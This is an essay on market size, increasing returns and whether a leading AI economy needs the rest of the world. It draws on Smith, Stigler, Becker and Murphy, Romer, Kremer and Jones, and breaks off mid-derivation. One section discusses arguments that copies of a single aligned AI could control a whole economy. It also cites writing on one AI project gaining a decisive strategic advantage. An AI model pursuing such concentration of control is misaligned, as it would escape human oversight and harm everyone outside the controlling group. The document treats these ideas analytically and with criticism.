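# Market size, increasing returns, and whether a leading AI economy needs the world's scale

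## The question, and the different meanings of scale

Economists have long linked the size of a market or population to productivity. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the extent of the market, meaning the total demand producers can reach, limits how finely they can divide their work. Growth theorists have since added that a larger population produces more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. On both accounts, large, connected economies have an advantage over small, isolated ones. Smith and his successors wrote about economies in which the number of workers changes slowly, since a child takes two decades to grow up and learn a trade. If a country could use AI systems in place of workers and researchers, it could add more of these systems as fast as it could build and power computers.

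No country today comes close to producing everything it needs. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives computer chips as an example: firms in different countries carry out separate, essential steps in making them, and no country could do every step alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. Countries also rely on each other's ideas. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, points out that Taiwan and China both benefit from ideas created throughout the world, so neither country's own population is what matters for its growth. The question is whether an AI leader, meaning the country or bloc with the most capable AI and the means to use it widely, would still need the rest of the world if it could copy workers and researchers at will.

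### Five things that people call scale

The answer depends on what the rest of the world supplies, and the word "scale" covers at least five different things.

Smith had in mind the finer specialization that a larger market allows. A village of a thousand people can keep one general doctor busy, while a city of several million can support a surgeon who operates only on children's hearts and does it better because of the daily practice.

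Larger sales also spread fixed costs, the costs that stay the same however many units a firm sells. A film that costs $50 million to make costs the studio $50 per viewer if 1 million people watch it and $1 per viewer if 50 million do.

More people also means more researchers. Jones quotes William Petty, a writer on taxation, who observed in 1682 that one ingenious person is more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400. If a talent occurs once in a million births, 4 million people will include about four who have it, while a group of 400 has a 1 in 2,500 chance of including even one.

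A larger market can make an invention worth attempting. Suppose a new drug costs $1 billion to develop and earns $100 in profit per patient. A company must reach 10 million patients to break even, so one that can reach only 1 million won't develop the drug. The arithmetic is close to that of the film, but a small audience raises the film's cost per viewer, whereas a small market may mean that the drug never exists.

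Finally, a larger economy has more physical resources, such as land, ore, electricity, factories and workers. A farmer with two equal fields harvests twice as much grain as a farmer with one.

Physical resources are a matter of goods, and so mostly is specialization, which concerns how people arrange their working time. Researchers and the customers who reward them are a matter of ideas. Fixed costs can be either, since a railway tunnel's cost comes from digging and a chip design's comes mostly from thinking. AI copies affect these five things unequally. One more copy of an AI researcher adds to research immediately but adds no copper ore, and whether it adds a customer depends on who spends the income it earns.

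### Rival inputs, nonrival ideas and returns to scale

The economist Paul Romer drew the line between goods and ideas. A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it at the same time. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the examples of an hour of a surgeon's time and a litre of irrigation water. An idea is nonrival because any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Jones retells one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, minerals, salts and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Each child needs a separate glass, but every glass can be made from the same recipe.

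Returns to scale describe how output changes when a producer increases the inputs. If a factory with 100 workers makes 1,000 computers a month, an identical factory with another 100 identical workers can use the same design to make another 1,000. Doubling the rival inputs, here the workers and buildings, doubles output, which economists call constant returns. If engineers also find a design that lets each worker make twice as many computers, the two factories make 4,000. Doubling the workers, the buildings and the knowledge quadruples output, which is increasing returns to scale. In symbols, if output is *Y* = *F*(*A*, *X*), where *A* is the stock of knowledge and *X* the rival inputs, then *F*(*A*, 2*X*) = 2*Y* and *F*(2*A*, 2*X*) > 2*Y*.

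Jones treats constant returns to the rival inputs as a benchmark, but Smith's argument gives a reason to expect increasing returns. A firm with 200 workers can divide the work more finely instead of running two copies of the same factory, and may then make more than 2,000 computers with the old design. Specialization is therefore a separate source of increasing returns that operates even when nobody has a new idea.

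Because ideas are nonrival, average income depends on the total stock of ideas and not on ideas per head. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the first spreadsheet program can make every office worker with a computer more productive. This is why Jones argues that a growing number of researchers can go on raising living standards for everyone. Patents and secrecy can still stop people from using an idea, and people can forget one, as Europe forgot how the Romans made concrete. A leader that stopped trading would therefore lose foreign goods at once but might lose foreign ideas only in part, depending on what others published and what they hid.

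An AI worker combines the two kinds of input. The trained model is a file, which its owner can copy to any number of data centres. Each running copy, however, occupies chips and draws electricity that no other copy can use at that moment. Jones makes a similar distinction for people in his 2004 chapter. A scientist cannot work on two projects at once, although two scientists can use the same chip design. The model's owner can therefore copy AI researchers "at will" only up to the limit of the available compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems.

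### Complements

Compute is one of several possible limits, because inputs often work only in combination. Economists call inputs complements when one cannot easily replace another, so that the scarcest limits output. Bicycles are an extreme case. A workshop with 200 wheels can make only 100 bicycles, whether it has 100 frames or 1,000.

Most inputs complement each other less strictly than that, but even loose complements can limit output. Suppose an economy combines thinking (*T*) and physical work (*P*) by the formula 2/(1/*T* + 1/*P*). With one unit of each, it produces 1. With a hundred units of thinking and one of physical work, it produces 1.98, and more thinking can never bring it to 2. Forethought expects the thinking that AI supplies to be a strong complement to manual labour, machines and raw materials, most of which lie outside any one country. Full automation, in which machines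 can do every task that production and research need, including physical tasks, would end a country's dependence on other countries' manual workers but not on their raw materials.

### Level effects and growth effects

Losing access to the world could make a leader's economy smaller than it would otherwise have been, or make it grow more slowly for good. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, calls the one-time change a level effect and the lasting change in growth rate a growth effect. An economy that produces 100 and grows 2 percent a year reaches 200 after 35 years. If it loses 5 percent of its output once and then keeps growing at 2 percent, it reaches 190. If instead its growth rate falls to 1.5 percent, it reaches only 168, and the gap keeps widening.

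Lucas classed trade barriers among the level effects, which change the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Removing an inefficiency that lowers output by 5 percent, a loss he thought enormous, adds only half a percentage point to annual growth if the gain is spread over ten years, and nothing after that. His conclusion follows from a model in which technology improves at a rate that nothing in the economy can change. Lucas conceded that the evidence linking trade policy to growth was a paradox for that theory.

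In theories where researchers produce the technology, size still mainly affects the level of income. According to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the long-run growth rate is the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their productivity. If the degree is 0.5 and research effort grows 4 percent a year, income per person grows 2 percent. If a country in this position loses half the research effort it draws on and the remaining half keeps growing at 4 percent, growth eventually returns to 2 percent, but income ends up about 29 percent below its old path, because the square root of one half is 0.71. Level effects can be much larger than the 5 percent in Lucas's example.

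One-time gains in output can also look like growth effects while they last. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that bottlenecks from scarce inputs may stop AI from raising growth permanently but still allow a very large one-time gain, which would mean very fast growth if it arrived quickly. A tenfold rise in output over eight years, for example, is growth of 33 percent a year.

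### Two senses of "need"

Writers on AI and power had long argued over the related question of whether a single AI project could pull ahead of everyone else, as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, had envisioned. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that this might happen even if AI developed gradually, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed his reasoning. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson asked whether a whole country could outgrow the others.

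People who say that a leading AI economy needs the rest of the world may mean that it could not grow fast without other economies, or that it could not grow faster than all of them combined, which it would have to do to end up with most of the world's output.

A model from Erdil and Besiroglu shows how a country might grow fast alone. They assume that AI can do the work of an average American worker, that technology does not improve and that returns to scale are constant. Each year the economy saves a share *s* of its output and invests it in more AI workers and the machines they use, which produce the next year's output. Growth passes 30 percent a year, which doubles output in under three years, if an AI worker costs no more than about $150,000 × *s*^(10/7). They put the cost at $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a rough estimate of the human brain's computing speed, so a saving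 rate of 20 percent is enough.

With constant returns, the size of the economy doesn't affect the growth rate in this calculation. An economy four times as large invests four times as much and grows by the same percentage, so a country with a quarter of the world's output would grow as fast as the whole world could. The calculation's weak point is the price of the hardware, which Erdil and Besiroglu took from the Nvidia H100. That chip cost about $30,000 and came out of the international supply chain, which a country in autarky, trading with no one, would lose. If autarky tripled the cost of an AI worker to $45,000, the country would have to save about 43 percent of its output to keep growing at 30 percent a year. If it instead kept saving 20 percent, its growth would fall to roughly 14 percent, which is still several times faster than any rich economy grows today. In this model, the leader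 benefits from the world's chip industry but can grow without it at a higher cost. This result depends on the assumption that every essential import has a substitute at some finite cost.

Outgrowing everyone else is a harder test. Under constant returns, a leader with a quarter of world output that grows 30 percent a year, like the rest of the world, keeps its quarter. Increasing returns make its position worse, because larger economies then grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output: *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. If the leader starts at 25, the other countries trade with one another as a single bloc of 75, and *k* is 0.001, the leader at first grows 2.5 percent a year and the bloc 7.5 percent. After ten years the leader produces 33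 and the bloc 300, and the bloc is growing 30 percent a year, a rate the leader would reach only after about 37 years. The leader's share of world output has fallen from 25 percent to 10 percent, although its growth has sped up throughout.

This is a toy model, in which the bloc's output becomes infinite in year 14. Forethought's version assumes that every country gets the same AI on the same day, so the leader has no lead. The model does show that a country can grow fast without the rest of the world and still fall steadily behind it.

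A leader can also outgrow the others without growing fast. If it grew 3 percent a year on its own while the others grew 2 percent, it would take about 113 years to go from a quarter of world output to half. Trade can make the leader richer than it would be alone while reducing its share of world output. If an exchange raises the leader's output by 10 percent and its partners' output by 20 percent, the leader's share falls from 25 percent to about 23 percent.

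## The division of labour and the size of the market

Smith set out his argument about specialization in the first three chapters of *The Wealth of Nations*, starting with what workers gain when they divide a job among themselves.

### Smith's pin workshop

Smith had visited a small workshop where ten men made pins. In his first chapter, online as Econlib's *Of the Division of Labor*, he counted about eighteen operations in the trade. One man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, and others make the heads, fix them on, whiten the pins and put them into paper. The ten men made about 12 pounds of pins a day, or more than 48,000 pins, which comes to 4,800 each. Smith thought that an untrained man working alone could not make 20 a day and might not make one. On those figures, dividing the work multiplied output per man at least 240 times, though this overstates the gain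 from dividing the work, because the man working alone has not learned the trade.

Smith put the gain from dividing labour down to practice, saved time and machinery. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, and one who made them now and then could make 800 to 1,000. Smith had seen boys under twenty who had only ever made nails produce more than 2,300. Workers also save time by not changing tasks. A weaver who keeps a small farm loses time walking between his loom and his field, and then, Smith thought, dawdles before settling into the new job. People who spend all day on one operation also tend to find easier ways of doing it, often by inventing a machine. Smith told of a boy who worked the valve of an early steam engine and tied a string to it so that the engine moved the valve while he played with his friends. According to the editor's notes in AdamSmithWorks'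 *The Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, this story is largely mythical and comes from a misreading of a book from 1744.

In the third chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith argued that the size of the market limits the division of labour. In the Scottish Highlands, he wrote, every farmer had to be his own butcher, baker and brewer. A nailer who made 1,000 nails a day would make 300,000 in a working year, but in the remote Highlands he could not sell even 1,000 a year, so nobody there could live by making nails.

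Cheaper transport enlarges a market even when the population stays the same. Smith reckoned that a wagon with two men and eight horses took about six weeks to carry four tons from London to Edinburgh and bring a similar load back. In the same time, a ship with six or eight men could carry 200 tons each way, as much as 50 wagons with 100 men and 400 horses. He probably exaggerated, since an editor in 1805 put a wagon's load at eight tons, but even then the ship did the work of 25 wagons. Smith used this difference to explain why industry developed first along coasts and navigable rivers. A large country with good internal transport could also be a large market by itself. Smith believed that ancient Egypt, India and China had all grown rich from trade on their own rivers and canals, and that none of them had encouraged foreign commerce.

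### How markets grow

Young (1928), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress*, thought that Smith had missed the main point about machinery, which is that dividing a complicated process into simple steps lets machines do some of them. A specialised machine is worth buying only if it will be used enough. It would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail. A firm that expects to sell a hundred cars should mostly use standard tools, and Henry Ford's methods would have lost money even at sales that many other carmakers would have called large. Young called production with specialised machines "roundabout", because people first make the tools and then use them to make the product.

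Young also argued that a market's size depends on its buying power as well as its area and population, and that a country can buy only as much as it can produce. When shoemakers become more productive, they can buy more cloth, which lets weavers install better looms and buy more shoes in return. Young concluded that a country could keep getting richer in this way even with a constant population and no new scientific discoveries, as long as demand kept responding and larger output kept lowering costs.

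On Young's view, an AI leader could enlarge its own market by producing more, even if its population stayed the same. AI workers don't buy goods themselves, but their owners can spend or invest what the workers earn. Young added that the kinds of production must stay in proportion. A country that made a hundred times as much software but no more copper or housing would not have a market a hundred times as large.

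Growth of this kind also takes time. Young thought that even an industrial dictator with perfect foresight could not fit half a century of ordinary progress into a few years. People would have to learn new trades and move to new places, and the country would have to build up its capital, which costs more the faster it is done. AI copies would largely remove the delay from learning and moving, but they would do less to speed up building, since power stations and factories take time to put up even when the designers work instantly.

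In *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951), the economist George Stigler asked why, if Smith was right, every industry had not become a monopoly. If larger output always lowers costs, the largest firm should be able to undersell its rivals, yet many industries have plenty of competing firms. Stigler answered that a firm performs many functions, such as buying materials, making parts and finding customers. Some of these become cheaper with volume and others become more expensive, so the firm as a whole stops growing. In a small industry, each firm has to perform every function itself, but once the industry is large enough, a specialist can take over a function that becomes cheaper with volume and perform it for all the firms.

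Early American cotton mills built their own machine shops to make and repair their machines. The shops later became a separate industry, which gave up sidelines such as locomotives and machine tools as it grew. When the cotton market declined in the 1920s, the machinery firms broadened their range again and made paper machinery, oil burners and refrigerators. Specialisation had gone further in the gun trade in Birmingham, England, which employed about 5,800 people in 1861, most of them in one small district. A master gun-maker often owned only a warehouse. He bought barrels, locks and triggers from separate makers and passed them along a chain of specialists, one of whom might only prepare the front sight.

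Stigler's statistics were weaker than his examples. Among American manufacturing companies with two or more plants, the share in which one plant supplied another fell from 13 percent in 1919 to 10 percent in 1937. He admitted that companies whose plants supplied one another might still have produced a larger share of manufacturing output, because firms with several plants had probably grown in importance. *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002) confirms Stigler's prediction in a formal model for competitive markets that any firm can enter. Those conditions fit cotton machinery better than advanced chip-making, where a single company, ASML, makes the most advanced printing machines.

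Stigler's theory suggests that if a leader cut itself off, its firms would have fewer customers and would take back work that they now leave to foreign specialists. Stigler warned that small economies could copy America's current production methods but not its ways of improving them, because they would lack the surrounding network of specialized suppliers and staff. If he was right, a small economy would lose some of its ability to adapt as well as some of its output.

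### How much a larger market is worth

Economists often express Smith's idea with a model in which producers combine many specialized inputs, such as the lenses, lasers and chemicals used to make chips. Supplying each input takes a fixed amount of work, *f*, before the first unit is made. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily one input can replace another. If *s* is 4, a 1 percent rise in the price of one input leads buyers to use about 4 percent less of it relative to the others.

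If producers use *n* inputs in equal amounts *x*, their output is *Y* = *n*^(*s*/(*s* − 1)) × *x*. They use *nx* units in total, so each unit yields *n*^(1/(*s* − 1)). When *s* = 4, a unit yields 1 with a single input and 2 with eight inputs, because the cube root of 8 is 2. The same amount of material therefore produces twice as much when the inputs are more specialized.

The number of inputs depends on the size of the market. Each supplier must sell enough to recover its fixed cost, so an economy with twice as many workers can support twice as many suppliers. If *L* is the number of workers, the number of inputs is proportional to *L*/*f*, and output per worker is proportional to

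(*L*/*f*)^(1/(*s* − 1)).

With *s* = 4, doubling the market raises productivity by about 26 percent, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. A leader that keeps only a quarter of its former market loses about 37 percent, since the cube root of one quarter is 0.63. The result depends heavily on *s*:

| Elasticity of substitution (*s*) | Gain from doubling the market | Loss from keeping a quarter of it |
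|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 50% |
| 4 | 26% | 37% |
| 6 | 15% | 24% |
| 11 | 7% | 13% |

All the losses in the table assume that trade was frictionless before the break, so the leader could buy foreign inputs as cheaply as its own. Real trade involves freight, tariffs, foreign regulations and foreign languages. Suppose the leader has 25 units of the world's workers and the others have 75, but trade barriers make foreign inputs so much more expensive that the 75 are worth only 25 to the leader. Its market is then 50 before the break and 25 after it, and with *s* = 4 it loses 21 percent instead of 37. Measured gains from trade account for these barriers by starting from how much a country actually buys abroad.

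The formula instead understates the loss when an input has no good substitute. Using a single value of *s* assumes that every input is equally replaceable, but a chip factory cannot make up for a missing printing machine by using more chemicals. Until the leader learned to make the machine itself, its loss could be far larger than the table shows.

In this model the loss is a level effect, which the leader could make up by growing. If its workforce, including AI workers, grew 30 percent a year, its home market would reach the size of the old world market in a little over five years. The rest of the world would presumably have grown too.

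### Coordination costs

The formula leaves out the cost of getting specialists to work together. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1992) argued that this cost limits specialization more often than the size of the market does. A member of a large team gets only a small share of what the team produces and so has a reason to shirk. One specialist can hold up the rest by demanding better terms, and misunderstandings become more likely as more people have to exchange information.

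A large city has enough sick children for each paediatrician to treat a single disease. But parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to go from one doctor to another. Most paediatricians therefore treat everything, and specialists handle the diseases that take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer and liver disease.

In Becker and Murphy's model, a team of *n* people divides a job into *n* equal parts. Each member's output rises with *n*, because a narrower job gives more practice, but so does each member's share of the coordination costs. The team should grow until the gain from adding another member no longer exceeds the added cost. Suppose output per member is the square root of *n* and coordination costs each member 0.05 × *n*. The best team has 100 people, who each produce 10, lose 5 to coordination and keep 5. A market of 1,000 people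 then contains ten such teams. Doubling the market adds ten more teams without making anyone more productive, and cutting it to 250 people barely lowers what each person keeps.

In this model, larger teams become worthwhile as knowledge grows, because there is more for each specialist to master. At most 15 percent of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, while more than 75 percent of American physicians had specialized by the late twentieth century. Physicians in Canada and Western Europe, which are also rich and have access to the same medical science, specialized much less, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

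Becker and Murphy also found cases in which people or animals coordinate easily. Families in traditional societies divided their work extensively because their members cared about one another and had less reason to shirk. Honeybees divide work by age, but less so in smaller colonies. Bees in a colony have fewer conflicts of interest than workers in a firm, so group size seems to limit specialization even when members share a purpose. This is relevant to AI copies that share a goal, although bees inherit their roles and an AI system could take on any role its owner chose.

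### Smith's three reasons and AI copies

Each of Smith's nail-making boys had to spend years learning to make 2,300 nails a day, and the next boy had to learn the skill for himself. But if one AI system learns to inspect welds, its owner can copy the skill to every other system that runs the same model. Stigler quoted Benjamin Franklin on how hard it was to move an industry abroad, since each workman knew only his own part and could not manage without the others. A country with one trained AI system for each specialty could copy the whole team as often as it liked.

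Training the original still costs money, and a large market spreads that cost over more work. Rosen's *Specialization and Human Capital* (1983) makes a similar point about people. Learning a skill is a fixed cost, so the return is higher the more someone uses the skill. A surgeon whose training costs $700,000 and who works 70,000 hours in her career pays $10 in training for each hour of surgery. Once her time is full, more patients don't lower this figure, because the hospital needs a second surgeon, who must train too. An AI system's hours aren't limited in this way, because it can be copied. If it costs $700 million to train and its copies work 700 million hours in total, training costs $1 an hour, and ten times as many customers would reduce that to 10 cents.

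A leader that kept a quarter of the customers in this example would pay $4 an hour for training instead of $1. If the computing for each hour costs $5, the total rises by half, from $6 to $9. For a skill that people use ten times as much, such as programming, the total would rise only from $5.10 to $5.40. With AI copies, widely used skills therefore stay cheap in a closed economy, while rare ones become expensive. The increase would be smaller if one general system could learn thousands of rare skills in a single training run, because all its users would share the cost of training.

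AI loses very little time switching between tasks. A model that has drafted a contract can turn to a chemistry problem at once, whereas Smith's weaver dawdled between jobs. Factories will still lose time, because changing a press's tools means stopping it, whether a person or an AI system runs it.

Machinery is the one of Smith's reasons that AI changes least. A factory that makes a hundred cars can't justify specialized presses, however clever its engineers are. AI could help by making the presses cheaper to design. In the formula for specialized inputs, dividing the fixed cost *f* by four raises productivity as much as multiplying the workforce *L* by four. If AI engineers cut the fixed cost of every input by three quarters, a leader with a quarter of its old market would be as productive alone as it was when it traded with the whole world. But AI engineers can save only the part of the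 fixed cost that consists of thinking, and the factory would still need the steel in the press and the concrete under it. Other countries with similar AI would also cut their fixed costs, and a bloc with three times the leader's workers would still be about 44 percent more productive per worker at *s* = 4.

### One organization for a whole economy

If AI workers coordinate better than people, the limit that Becker and Murphy described would loosen. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that it would almost disappear. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do intellectual work as broadly as people can. Dai observed that many industries have large economies of scale, yet their companies stop growing at some point. He attributed this to coordination costs, which rise faster than the number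 of employees. Employees pursue their own aims, managers must check on them, and people hide information that would weaken their position. A company whose workers were all AI systems aligned with its chief executive would avoid most of these costs and could grow much larger.

Part of the gain would come from merging monopolies. Suppose a chip monopoly can make a chip for $100 and charges $200, and a data-centre company would earn $150 from it. The company doesn't buy, and the economy misses out on a $50 gain. If one owner controls both businesses, it can transfer the chip at $100 and capture that gain. Separate firms struggle to agree on a lower price because the buyer has an incentive to understate what the chip is worth to it. Dai pointed out in the comments on his post that copies of one AI could ask each other for the true value. He saw no efficiency reason why a single AI's copies should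 not control an entire economy, and he thought some countries might nationalize their productive resources to do this and then outcompete countries that did not.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling if AI reached human level and shared its overseer's aims, but he questioned several steps. When he worked in large companies, his difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Workers who all want the same thing would still have to tell each other what they know. Dai replied that a giant company could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who stepped in only where they could gain by working together. Shah then worried that the company would lose the competition that shows which firms do a job well, although he guessed that this loss was small.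 He came to agree that conflicting aims cost companies significantly more than the other problems did. Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had told him that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination".

Dai's proposal also conflicts with Smith's claim, at the start of the second chapter of *Wealth of Nations*, that no human wisdom planned the division of labour. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody could plan it well, because each person has only part of the knowledge an economy depends on, and prices bring those parts together. Becker and Murphy used this argument to explain why centrally planned economies would be expected to specialize less. They conceded that no systematic evidence existed on workers there, though firms in Communist Eastern Europe plainly did far too much in-house. Dai recalled that many Western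 intellectuals had once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, and he called this a cautionary tale about his own kind of theorizing. AI copies would remove the planner's problem of dishonest subordinates, which was severe in the Soviet Union, but it is an open question whether they could also collect and process as much information as markets do through prices.

Later critics have objected that removing one limit on size may leave others in place. An economy that runs on copies of one system may lose variety, since ten copies of the same engineer may all favour one car design where ten competing carmakers would try ten. Copies also share weaknesses, so if one AI system ran every bank and power station, a single flaw or attack could stop all of them at once. A country with ten different systems would probably keep most of its services going. Specialized systems might also outperform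 a single general one, as the researcher Eric Drexler has argued. Shah noted that such systems might not share one another's aims, which would bring back some of the coordination costs that Dai hoped to remove.

Even if Dai is right, a leader with lower coordination costs still needs scale. In the earlier example, with 1,000 people in the market and coordination costing 0.05 × *n*, the best team had only 100 members. If AI cuts that cost to 0.005 × *n*, the best team would have 10,000 members, so all 1,000 people work together and each produces 26.6 after coordination costs. Shrinking the market to 250 people, which made no difference before, now reduces output per person to 14.6, a loss of 45 percent. Better coordination makes the leader much richer, with or without trade, but it also increases the output the leader loses when its market shrinks.

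The leader could replace the missing 750 workers with AI copies if it had enough compute. It might also gain on the others if they remained divided among many companies and governments that could not coordinate as easily. Dai expected competition to push other countries towards the same centralized model. Shah doubted that countries compete on efficiency, since a less efficient country doesn't go out of business as a firm does, and voters may prefer to keep power dispersed. If the others adopted the model and had AI of similar quality, each could organize its economy just as efficiently, and the leader's advantage would have to come from better AI or more compute.

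## Why more people can mean faster invention

Specialization helps an economy get more from the knowledge it already has. A larger population may also help it add to that knowledge faster, because more people might have an idea that everyone can use. Growth theorists mostly accept this reasoning, but they disagree about whether a larger population permanently speeds up income growth or only raises the level of income. An AI leader that cut itself off from the world's researchers would lose far more in the first case than in the second.

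### Romer's growth equation

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) bases a model of growth on the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that many people can use the same idea at once. A design, unlike a skill, can outlast the person who created it, so people can accumulate designs without limit. Copying a design costs almost nothing, but a firm that charged only the cost of making one more unit of its product could never pay the engineers who designed it. Romer therefore assumed that inventors hold patents and work for profit.

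A patent on a widget stops other firms from making widgets. It doesn't stop them from reading the patent and using what they learn to design what Romer called a wodget. In his model, every researcher therefore works with the whole stock of existing designs. If *A* is that stock, *R* the number of researchers and *δ* a constant for how productive they are, the number of new designs in a year is

Δ*A* = *δ* × *R* × *A*.

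Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of knowledge, Δ*A*/*A* = *δR*, and in the model income per person grows at the same rate. If *δ* is 0.00002, a country with 1,000 researchers grows 2 percent a year and one with 2,000 researchers grows 4 percent. Growth doesn't slow as knowledge accumulates, because each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the stock of knowledge. With 100 existing designs, the 1,000 researchers add 2 a year, and with 10,000 designs they add 200.

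This last feature is an assumption. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was more an assumption than a result of the model, and that theory couldn't settle whether research opportunities were running out. He saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

Skilled people in the model can also work in factories, so the number of researchers depends on which job pays better. Romer's solution for the growth rate has the form

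*g* = (*δH* − *a*)/*b*,

where *H* is the total amount of skill in the country, in research and outside it, and *a* and *b* depend on how patient savers are and how heavily factories rely on skilled workers. Suppose *a* is 0.03, *b* is 2.5 and *δH* is 0.08. The country then grows 2 percent a year and employs a quarter of its skilled people in research. If it had always been fully integrated with an identical country, *δH* would be 0.16 and both would grow 5.2 percent. Growth more than doubles because research pays better in the larger economy, which raises the share of skilled people doing it from 25 to 32.5 percent. A country with less than three eighths of the original amount of skill would do no research and would not grow at all.

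Romer measured *H* by education and training, so a country with many people but little schooling counts as small. He concluded that even in China and India, a large home market could not substitute for trade with countries that had more skilled people. In his model, extra unskilled workers don't affect growth. They enlarge the market for new machines, which makes research more profitable, but they also make skilled people more valuable in factories. These two effects cancel exactly, though Romer warned that slightly different assumptions could make either one larger.

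### Kremer's model of population

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used the same idea to explain how the human population has grown since prehistory. He combined it with the English economist Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population grows until food runs short.

Kremer's model begins with output, which people produce from land using the technology of the time:

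*Y* = *A* × *P*^*α* × *T*^(1 − *α*).

*A* is the level of technology, *P* the population, *T* the amount of land and *α* a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour contributes. Land is fixed, so Kremer set *T* equal to 1. Dividing output by *P* gives income per person, *y* = *A*/*P*^(1 − *α*). Income per person falls as population grows because each person has less land to work with. If *α* is two thirds, a population eight times as large with the same technology has half the income per person, since the cube root of 8 is 2.

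Malthus's argument fixes the size of the population. When income is above a subsistence level *ȳ*, more children survive and the population grows, and when it is below that level, the population shrinks. Kremer assumed for simplicity that this adjustment is immediate, so income always equals *ȳ*. Solving for the population gives

*P* = (*A*/*ȳ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)).

With *α* at two thirds the exponent is 3, so a 1 percent improvement in technology raises the population by about 3 percent. In this world, the plough and the water mill increase the population without making people richer.

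Kremer then assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to the population, Δ*A*/*A* = *gP*, where *g* is each person's research productivity. Since the population grows 1/(1 − *α*) times as fast as technology, its own growth rate is

Δ*P*/*P* = [*g*/(1 − *α*)] × *P*.

Twice as many people grow twice as fast. Money in a bank account at a fixed interest rate takes as long to go from $1,000 to $2,000 as from $1 million to $2 million, but in Kremer's model each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Using estimates of world population over the past million years, Kremer found that each additional billion people went with about 0.524 percentage points of extra annual growth. Those figures give the following doubling times:

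| World population at the start | Growth rate at the start | Years until it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.05% | 954 |
| 1 billion | 0.52% | 95 |
| 2 billion | 1.05% | 48 |
| 4 billion | 2.10% | 24 |

Starting from a billion people, all later doublings would take a total of 191 years, after which the population would be infinite. Three electrical engineers made this kind of calculation in 1960 and gave the date of infinite population as Friday, 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. The actual growth rate peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. By the 1980s it had fallen to 1.8 percent, even though the world had nearly 50 percent more people than in 1960.

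Kremer explained the slowdown by dropping the assumption that population adjusts immediately. People can have only so many children, so when technology improves quickly enough, population can't keep up and income rises above subsistence. Richer people then choose to have fewer children, so population growth falls while technology continues to improve. An economy that could build researchers as fast as it could pay for them would not face this limit, although it would face others.

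In Kremer's model, as in Jones's example of Taiwan and China, the relevant population is everyone whose ideas can reach a country. Kremer attributed Belgium's wealth to its skills and institutions, which let it use technology invented elsewhere. He expected larger populations to progress faster only where no ideas passed between populations. An AI leader that did not trade but still read foreign research would resemble Belgium. If it also lost access to foreign ideas, it would have to rely on the people and AI systems inside its borders.

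Extra people also don't always add ideas. When Kremer wrote, poor countries with large populations, such as China and India, produced little research, which suggests that people with higher incomes invent more easily. If land contributes a third of output, doubling the population with unchanged technology cuts income per person by 21 percent. If each person's inventiveness depended on the cube of income, it would fall by half, and twice as many people would produce no more inventions than before. Kremer thought a larger population would reduce invention only if inventiveness depended even more steeply on income. Over the long run the problem largely disappears, because in his model better technology makes the population grow and incomes don't fall.

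### Researchers multiplied but growth did not

Romer's equation fits twentieth-century data poorly. Jones (1995) found that the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, that increase would have raised a growth rate of 2 percent a year to 10 percent. But American productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't account for, had no upward trend. In Japan, the number of researchers more than tripled between 1965 and 1987 while productivity growth declined.

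Defenders of the equation could say that something else had held growth back. Jones replied that this factor would have had to worsen exponentially, at the exact pace needed to cancel the exponential rise in research, and he found it hard to think of such a factor. Comparing countries would not have settled the question, because they borrow each other's technology.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model to fit these facts. In a general form that later economists use, new ideas are

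Δ*A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*.

The power *λ* measures how well researchers work in large numbers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. It is below 1 if they often duplicate each other's work, and above 1 if they help one another enough, as the economist Simon Kuznets thought happened in cities. The power *φ* measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Romer's equation has *φ* = 1. If *φ* is 0.5, a fourfold increase in the stock of ideas makes each researcher only twice as productive, so the same number of researchers can't keep the stock growing at the same rate. A negative *φ* means that discoveries make the next ones harder, perhaps because people find the easy ideas first.

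To find the long-run growth rate, divide by *A*:

Δ*A*/*A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ*/*A*^(1 − *φ*).

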